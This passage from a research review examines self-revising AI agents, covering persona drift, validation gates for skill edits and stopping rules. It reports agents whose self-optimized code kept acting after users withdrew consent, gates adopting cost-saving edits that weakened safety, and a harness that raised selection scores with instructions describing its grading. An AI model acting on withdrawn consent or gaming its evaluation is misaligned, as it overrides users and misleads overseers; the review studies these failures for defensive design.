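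However, GPT-4o mini's answers were about as far from the baseline when it had the edited description and no memories (0.153, versus 0.149 after the restoration). Adding almost any text to a model's input can change its answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of the edit. The pilot also compared each baseline answer only with itself, so it doesn't show how much two answers from an unchanged agent would differ.

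Despite these doubts, an operator who restores a character file should also check the memories the agent stored while using the edited file, and then test the agent's behaviour. The restored file could match the original exactly even if those memories still affected how the agent behaves.

### Character shifts without self-editing

An agent's manner can also change when nobody edits the description of its character. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions, mostly programming work, in which the agents did not rewrite their own character. They copied the conversation at several points, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

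One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model that said it had no preferences after the filler might answer "Python" after the real session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. After one real session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.165 points lower on average across all 57 sessions, but when Ding and colleagues used judge models from five families, the judges disagreed even on the direction of the change. The gap also varies widely among newer models: it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. A model that names a favourite language has changed its manner, but not necessarily its values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) looked at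 values more directly in simulated conversations and found little movement. By its stricter measure, values shifted in 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller Google model.

To attribute drift to self-revision, a study needs a comparison agent that does the same work but can't edit its own description. If both agents drift equally, the edits aren't the cause. Timing could also help distinguish the effect of the edits from that of the work. In the coding sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, whereas edits that build on one another should produce growing drift. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences almost fully restored its usual manner in those sessions. Such a reminder would do little for an agent whose standing instructions had changed, since it would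 read the new instructions again in the next session.

### Permission rules under pressure to save money

The experiment closest to a quota is in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). In every generation, a language model had to propose two new versions of an agent's program, but an acceptance gate could reject both and keep the current one, so the quota applied only to proposals. The programs were code rather than descriptions of character, so the researchers could check every action against a record of what the user had permitted.

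In one of four types of task, the program needed a simulated user's consent before it acted. Asking cost 12 units and acting cost 1, so the easiest way to save was to ask less often. The editing model was told to cut costs without weakening any permission rule. For the first three generations, the gate normally used only half of its 24 tests, and after that it used all of them. The table shows the results after 12 generations.

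| Aim and method of editing | Consent histories that ended unsafe, of 72 | Average cost saved, all four types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Cut costs, each edit building on the last | 48 | 60.9% |
| Cut costs, each edit starting from the original | 7 | 47.9% |
| Make the code clearer, each edit building on the last | 30 | 33.1% |
| Make the code clearer, each edit starting from the original | 16 | 24.0% |
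| Cut costs, with all tests from the first generation | 0 | 43.4% |

A typical unsafe program stored the user's consent and kept acting on it after the user withdrew it. In one recorded case, the user withdrew consent after the second of four requests to publish something, and the program carried out all four. The week 3 edit to the file-deletion rule creates the same risk, because one early "yes" covers everything that follows.

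Starting each edit from the original program didn't prevent failures. When the aim was to cut costs, 63 of the 72 consent histories became unsafe at some point with this method, compared with 61 when each edit built on the last. But far more histories recovered when edits started from the original, probably because the editing model was given correct code each time. An agent that revises a character file could also start from its designers' text each time, with its later lessons listed separately.

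When the current program and both proposals failed the tests, the gate left the current program running despite having detected the fault. In a follow-up experiment, this accounted for all 346 unsafe generations that occurred after full testing began, 345 of them with Qwen3 Coder as the editing model. This weakness matters for any no-change option, because keeping the current program is safe only if it still passes the tests. If it fails, the operator needs to restore an earlier version that passes or pause the agent. When the researchers added such a rollback rule, all 288 histories across the four types of task ended with fully correct programs, and the average saving was 43.5%.

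The earlier version has to pass the current tests, because old results can go out of date. In another experiment, the researchers changed the permission rules partway through, so that withdrawing one permission could end another that depended on it. In 22 of 48 histories, the archive kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive also contained a correct one. After the researchers refreshed the scores, the archive chose programs that were correct on the main tests in all 48 histories. On new combinations of events, five of the 48 chosen programs still failed, three by acting without permission and two by not doing permitted work.

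Stronger editing models helped but did not prevent every failure. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed correct in all 792 generations of the follow-up when the rules were unchanged. When the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs it had optimized became unsafe, while the original programs remained correct.

These results don't show that the quota caused the harm. Every loop had to produce two proposals per generation, yet the number of unsafe consent histories ranged from 0 to 48, depending on the tests and each edit's starting point. The unedited originals stayed correct, so the failures came from edits the gate had adopted. Such a gate can adopt edits that lower costs but make safety worse, which is one way measured and true scores can diverge.

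Zhang and colleagues also tested customer service agents for airlines and shops, where the loop revised the agent's workflow notes and its choice of which past messages to keep. These notes are closer to a character file than the permission programs are. In seven saved conversations, the customer withdrew permission for a change, and the researchers checked whether the agent still proposed to make it. The agent did so in 63 of 672 tests before any revisions and in 57 after six generations. Without the tests before revision, the researchers could easily have blamed those 57 failures on self-revision.

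## Tests of rules that let an agent decline a change

A gate can fail by keeping an incumbent that no longer passes its own tests, as happened in some of the permission programs. When the incumbent is sound, the gate's effect depends on how much better a proposal must score to replace it. The gate in He's eight-step loops accepted ties, which let through edits that changed only the wording. Stricter gates require a higher score, sometimes by a set margin or by more than chance would explain. More cycles end with the agent unchanged under stricter rules.

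### SkillOpt's small edits

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model performs tasks using a skill document and a second model edits the document. At each step, the first model attempts 40 tasks. The second model reads the successes and failures in groups of eight, so that one odd failure is less likely to produce a new rule. It then proposes additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them, and applies at most four, a limit that falls to two later in the run.

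SkillOpt replaces the current document with the edited one only if the edited one scores strictly higher on a separate set of validation tasks. After a rejection, it records the failed edits and the drop in score, and shows this record to the editing model in later steps. Without the record, scores fell by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points on three benchmarks. A rejected proposal can therefore still be useful, which is one reason to require proposals.

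GPT-5.5 averaged 82.3% on six benchmarks with the finished skill documents and 58.8% without any. Each document that Yang and colleagues examined resulted from only one to four accepted edits.

Chance probably contributed a little to these scores. On three of the benchmarks, the headline figure is the best result from the different settings tried, so the optimizer's curse applies to the researchers' choices too. Two runs listed with the same four-edit limit scored 56.5 and 61.3 on LiveMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. Removing the limit lowered the second score to 57.3, a smaller change than the gap between those two runs. These effects are far too small to explain an average gain of 23.5 points.

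Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, says in a post about SkillOpt that skills revised without such controls tend to grow longer and drift with each rewrite. Yang and colleagues say the gate stops harmful edits from accumulating. Their component tests removed the edit limit, the record of rejections and a slower kind of update, but never the gate, so they don't show how SkillOpt would have performed without it.

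### The same loop with and without a gate

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a similar system called VALVE. An agent attempts each of about 1,000 programming tasks from one project three times. If some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, the model compares them and writes up to three general principles and three specific skills. VALVE tests the enlarged collection on 50 fixed validation tasks and keeps the new entries only if the success rate rises by at least two percentage points. The ungated version keeps every new entry, which is close to a quota on adopted changes, except that a task triggers no update if all three attempts succeed or all three fail.

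The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved at the end, averaged over four projects.

| Model | Before any changes | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 65.9 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 94.8 |

Over all 12 runs, the agents gained 14.9 points with the gate and 0.9 without it. The ungated agents improved at first, peaking at an average of 7.0 points above their starting scores, but they lost nearly all of that by the end, and four of the 12 finished below where they started. The ungated agents stored 4,446 principles and skills in total, compared with 396 for the gated agents.

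GPT-5.5 did gain 8.2 points when it adopted every change without a gate. Adopting everything again helped most on the project with the most room for improvement, where GPT-5.5 had started at only 38.2%. Almost all of the gain came from that project, and it gained one point on each of the other three.

Melcer and colleagues had found little benefit from being able to reject a bad prompt, but their loops ran for only ten rounds. VALVE's loops ran for up to 100 updates, which gave bad entries far more time to pile up.

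Some of VALVE's gain may not carry over to ordinary work. One stored skill, worth 10.3 points on its own in one project, is to inspect the commit that introduced the bug and undo every change in it. This works well on the benchmark because its designers planted the bugs, but real bugs often have no single commit to inspect. The validation tasks also contained planted bugs, so the gate couldn't detect this problem.

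Li and colleagues also prove that a gate with a fixed margin must eventually stop accepting changes, because every accepted change has to raise the recorded validation score by at least the margin, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 75% with a margin of two points can therefore adopt at most 12 changes. With Claude on one project, VALVE accepted seven updates, the last about a third of the way through. Once no further change can pass the gate, an agent can't follow both the gate and a quota on adopted changes.

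### Counting wins and regressions

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps SkillOpt's method of proposing edits but replaces its gate, because a gain in the total score can hide regressions. For each task, the new gate compares the versions before and after the edit. It weighs regressions against wins, which are tasks that only the edited version solves, and ignores the other tasks because they don't help to choose between the versions.

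If an edit made no real difference, each task on which the versions disagree would be equally likely to be a win or a regression, like the toss of a coin. With w wins among m disagreements, SAGE calculates the chance of a record at least that good:

p = P(X ≥ w), where X is the number of heads in m tosses

SAGE accepts the edit only if p is below a chosen level. Eight tosses have 256 equally likely sequences, and 93 of these have at least five heads (56 have five, 28 have six, 8 have seven and 1 has eight). Five wins and three regressions therefore give p = 93/256, or 0.363, so a useless edit would do at least this well more than a third of the time. Eight wins and no regressions give p = 1/256, or 0.004.

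(The formula in the paper has "greater than" in place of "at least", which must be a slip. Read literally, it would give p = 0 for a single win with no regressions, so one lucky task would be enough for acceptance. It would also give 0 when the versions never disagree, whereas Wang and colleagues say that p is then 1 and the gate keeps the incumbent.)

SAGE can also count a regression as worse than a missed improvement. If one regression cancels λ wins, an edit breaks even when wins make up λ/(1 + λ) of the disagreements, so the coin must come up heads with that probability, which is two-thirds when λ = 2.

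| Wins | Regressions | p if both count equally | p if a regression counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.363 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.145 | 0.468 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.195 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

SkillOpt's gate would accept all four records. At the usual significance level of 0.05, SAGE would accept the last two if wins and regressions counted equally, and only the last if regressions counted double. SAGE also requires wins to exceed the weighted regressions and caps the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

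Wang and colleagues compared the two gates with four models on five benchmarks, giving both the same number of proposals. SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.5.

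The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single score. DeepSeek-V4's scores on four of the benchmarks, under both gates, are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each test had 82 questions. If so, the score rose by 12 questions on LiveMath and by two on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions.

A regression rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a gate that rejected every edit would achieve it too. The results don't include the starting documents' scores or the number of edits each gate accepted, so SAGE may have picked out good edits, or it may mostly have left a decent document alone while SkillOpt's gate accepted edits that made it worse. Either would be a reason to let an agent decline changes, but only the first would show that the agent was improving.

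The test also limits the error rate only for a single comparison. If an agent proposes 40 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a gate that commits an update only if it holds up over several paired runs. This makes an edit less likely to pass because of the model's own randomness, but repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from which tasks are in the test.

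### Making complexity pay for itself

Neither gate accounts for what a change costs to run. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds rules on cost and size to a loop that edits an agent's whole harness. On its coding benchmark, repeated runs of the unchanged harness differed by up to three passes in 178 attempts, and the loop treats any gain of three passes or fewer as noise.

The loop limits how many separate edits a proposal may combine. In the coding run, with t as the round number out of 20, the limit before rounding is:

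limit = 1 + 3 × ½(1 + cos(πt/20))

This gives 4 at the start, 2.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. Early proposals can combine several changes that depend on one another, while late proposals each contain a single edit, whose effect is easier to measure.

A proposal whose gain exceeds the noise may use more tokens, and the allowance grows with the gain. The coding run allows 10% more, plus 25% for each additional pass, so a proposal that gains seven passes may use up to 185% more. A proposal whose gain is within the noise must either save tokens or introduce a kind of component that no accepted edit has used. In the first round, two proposals added nearly the same reminder to check the work before finishing. One gained 3.9 points and qualified for adoption. The loop rejected the other because its gain of 1.7 points was within the noise and it used 26% more tokens.

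To limit clutter, the loop also flags a type of component for possible deletion if recent edits to it have brought no gain for about four rounds. Before any testing, a model rejects proposals that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark, to prevent cheating.

Xia and colleagues improved a harness on one benchmark in each of three fields, then ran it unchanged on five benchmarks not used in that process, where it gained between 1.8 and 4.7 points. A second run of the whole search also improved every score. The table shows how removing the rules affected scores on office tasks. The first column of scores comes from the tasks used to select edits, and the second is an average over three unseen benchmarks.

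| Version | Selection tasks | Unseen benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No added rules | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Rules for proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Rules for acceptance only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| All the rules (RRSI) | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without the added rules, the harness gained 3.4 points on the tasks used for selection and 0.6 on the unseen ones. With all the rules, it gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the unseen ones, so an operator who had only the selection scores would have chosen the harness that gained less on unseen tasks.

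Xia and colleagues report that the rules cut token use by 30% compared with evolution without them, though the figures in the table give a 36% reduction. The RRSI harness still used 55% more tokens than the original, so part of its improvement came from extra computing.

The version without added rules could also keep its current harness when no proposal scored higher, so the experiment compares a loose acceptance rule with a strict one. A quota on adopted changes would have been looser than either. Under the full set of rules, the office-task run tested 32 proposals in 20 rounds and accepted four edits, so at least 16 rounds left the harness unchanged.

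### Letting a library shrink

A gate that checks only new proposals won't remove an old entry that has stopped being useful. *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also propose removals. The system judges which of several edited images people would prefer, using a library of written guidelines (skills) and procedures for inspecting images (tools). In each round, a model reviews the system's mistakes and proposes to create, modify or retire an entry. The change takes effect only if it raises accuracy on the validation examples.

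Accuracy was 42.5% when the library was empty. The library grew to 13 entries, and accuracy settled at 52.5%. Around round 50 the system began removing entries, and by round 69 the library had seven and accuracy was 62.5%. The gate accepted 41.4% of proposals about tools but only 8.1% of those about skills. This fits the evidence from harness engineering that edits to code help more often than edits to prose, although the tools here are themselves written instructions.

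The validation set had only about 30 examples, so a rise of ten points is roughly three more right answers, which could have happened by chance at some point in the 77 rounds. On separate benchmarks, the finished library raised a small model's average from 30.3% to 45.7%. That supports the library as a whole but doesn't show how much the pruning contributed.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supports deletion more directly, with a controlled comparison. Agents worked on machine-learning problems for 50 or 100 rounds each, and after every round they could write down new skills or none. Compared with letting the skill library grow without limit, deleting any skill the agent had not selected for five rounds in a row improved results by 4.1% on average, merging similar skills by 2.2%, and turning the most useful skills into permanent rules by 3.0%. Deletion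 beat unlimited growth in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0% to 6.8%.

Some systems test revisions but accept additions without a test. In *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each skill comes with a checklist that predicts whether a run will succeed. A revised checklist replaces the old one only if it predicts past outcomes at least as well by three measures, but a new skill becomes available as soon as the model writes it. Since most changes that people and models think of are additions, the test applies to the less common kind of change.

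### Deciding when to stop

An agent can also decline to make any more proposals. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when a model that is revising a piece of code should stop. Each round costs c. The code has a score x between 0 and 1, and a perfect score is worth β. The best policy compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of going on:

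value = max(βx, −c + expected value after another round)

If revision helps less as the score rises, the decision to stop reduces to a single threshold. The model should stop once the expected gain from another round is worth less than the round costs. If a perfect score is worth $1 and a round costs one cent, the model should stop when the expected rise in score falls below 0.01.

Hammar and colleagues had three models revise solutions to 50 programming problems for ten rounds and used the results to estimate the thresholds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising at a steady rate. On 50 other problems, the threshold gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. This held for all three models and all four values of β they tried.

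A fixed number of rounds is a mild quota. The loop always kept the best code so far, so an unnecessary round could only waste money. The result is therefore evidence about the waste from requiring agents to propose changes, but not about the damage from requiring them to adopt changes.

The balance is also different for an agent's harness, because a better harness helps with every later task, while revised code solves one problem. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month, even a tiny improvement may justify many more rounds of searching. After an agent reaches a threshold, its score can fall below it again if its tools or users change, so somebody has to keep measuring after the revisions stop.

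### What strict gates cost

Strict gates reject real improvements. Suppose an edit has a 70% chance of winning each disagreement between the two versions. With eight disagreements, a gate that needs only more wins than regressions accepts this edit 81% of the time. A test at the 0.05 level needs at least seven wins, so it accepts the edit only 26% of the time, but it also cuts the acceptance rate for useless edits from 36% to 3.5%.

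More tests reduce this loss. With 40 disagreements, the strict gate requires 26 wins and accepts the same edit 81% of the time. But getting five times as many disagreements usually requires running about five times as many tasks. In Li and colleagues' analysis, halving the error that a gate tolerates takes roughly four times as many validation tasks.

VALVE makes at least 150 attempts at validation tasks for every proposal, and its runs took 122 hours on average with the gate, compared with 51 hours without it. When Li and colleagues varied the number of validation tasks with Claude on one project, the final success rate was 80.0% with none, 85.0% with ten, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. Going from 30 to 50 made almost no difference there, but they ran each size only once, and 30 tasks could easily be too few for an agent with more varied work.

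More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, a rival system called Meta-Harness got the highest score on the tasks used for selection. Its main addition was a 730-word set of instructions that began by describing how the work would be graded. On the unseen benchmarks, it scored 0.9 points higher than the harness it started from. A stricter statistical test would have given more confidence in accepting those instructions, because they did raise the score on the selection tasks.

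A fixed test can also become too easy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at Cambridge found that a long search stalled once the candidates were all so strong that the evaluator could not tell them apart. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine can therefore replace the models that grade its agents, subject to another gate. At set checkpoints, it adopts a new grader only if that grader is reliably better on examples with known answers, and it keeps the current one if they tie. After a replacement, it deletes all the old grader's scores because they no longer show which agent is better.

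A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the research papers an agent wrote under this arrangement, compared with 21.8% for an agent developed with a fixed grader on a similar budget. The higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that the papers were better, because all the reviewers were AI systems and one was a product of the same project. The gains on mathematical proofs were narrow and came late. The arrangement is also limited because the known answers can only test a grader on what they cover.

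### A quota on proposals with free rejection

One compromise is to require a proposal every cycle but let the gate reject it without penalty. The requirement still guards against complacency. RRSI works similarly, requesting new proposals every round and often adopting none.

Even when an agent can reject changes, frequent proposals carry some risk, because each one is another chance for a useless edit to pass by luck. An agent that makes one useless proposal a day will adopt about 18 in a year if its gate lets through 5% of them. It could adopt more than 130 if the gate accepts any five-to-three record. Retries also make a lucky pass more likely. The loop in *SkillProx* (2026) rolls back a rejected edit and tries again up to three times, with feedback from the failure. Three independent tries give a useless edit a 74% chance of passing if the chance on each try is 36%, and a 10% chance if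 it is 3.5%.

The more proposals a quota requires, the stricter the gate has to be, and the more validation tasks it needs to avoid rejecting good proposals. Testing one proposal a week thoroughly could easily be a better use of effort than testing one a day quickly. The kinds of proposal requested also matter. SkillSpec calls for four kinds, including simplifying the document, so an agent with nothing to add still has something worthwhile to try.

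### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare otherwise identical agents under a rule that they must change and a rule that they may change. The closest comparisons each differ in some other way. FixedBench gave agents permission to leave a program alone, but it tested single decisions about other people's code. The Darwin Gödel Machine was run only once with compulsory replacement, and that run had no archive. VALVE without its gate adopted everything it wrote, but no rule required it to write anything.

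A direct test would need at least three groups of agents with the same model, tasks and computing budget. The first group would have to adopt a change every cycle. The second would have to propose a change every cycle, but a gate could reject it. The third could end a cycle without proposing anything. Some agents in each group should start with a sound harness and others with a faulty one, because He's experiments suggest that the result depends on how much there is to fix. Researchers would score every version on held-out tasks and against the original specification.

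The comparison between the second and third groups would be the most informative, because nobody seems to have measured whether requiring an agent to propose something uncovers faults it would have missed or only fills the queue with weaker ideas. Researchers have already tested gates many times.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If final scores varied as much as the full Darwin Gödel Machine's did on Polyglot (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), researchers would need about 21 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.
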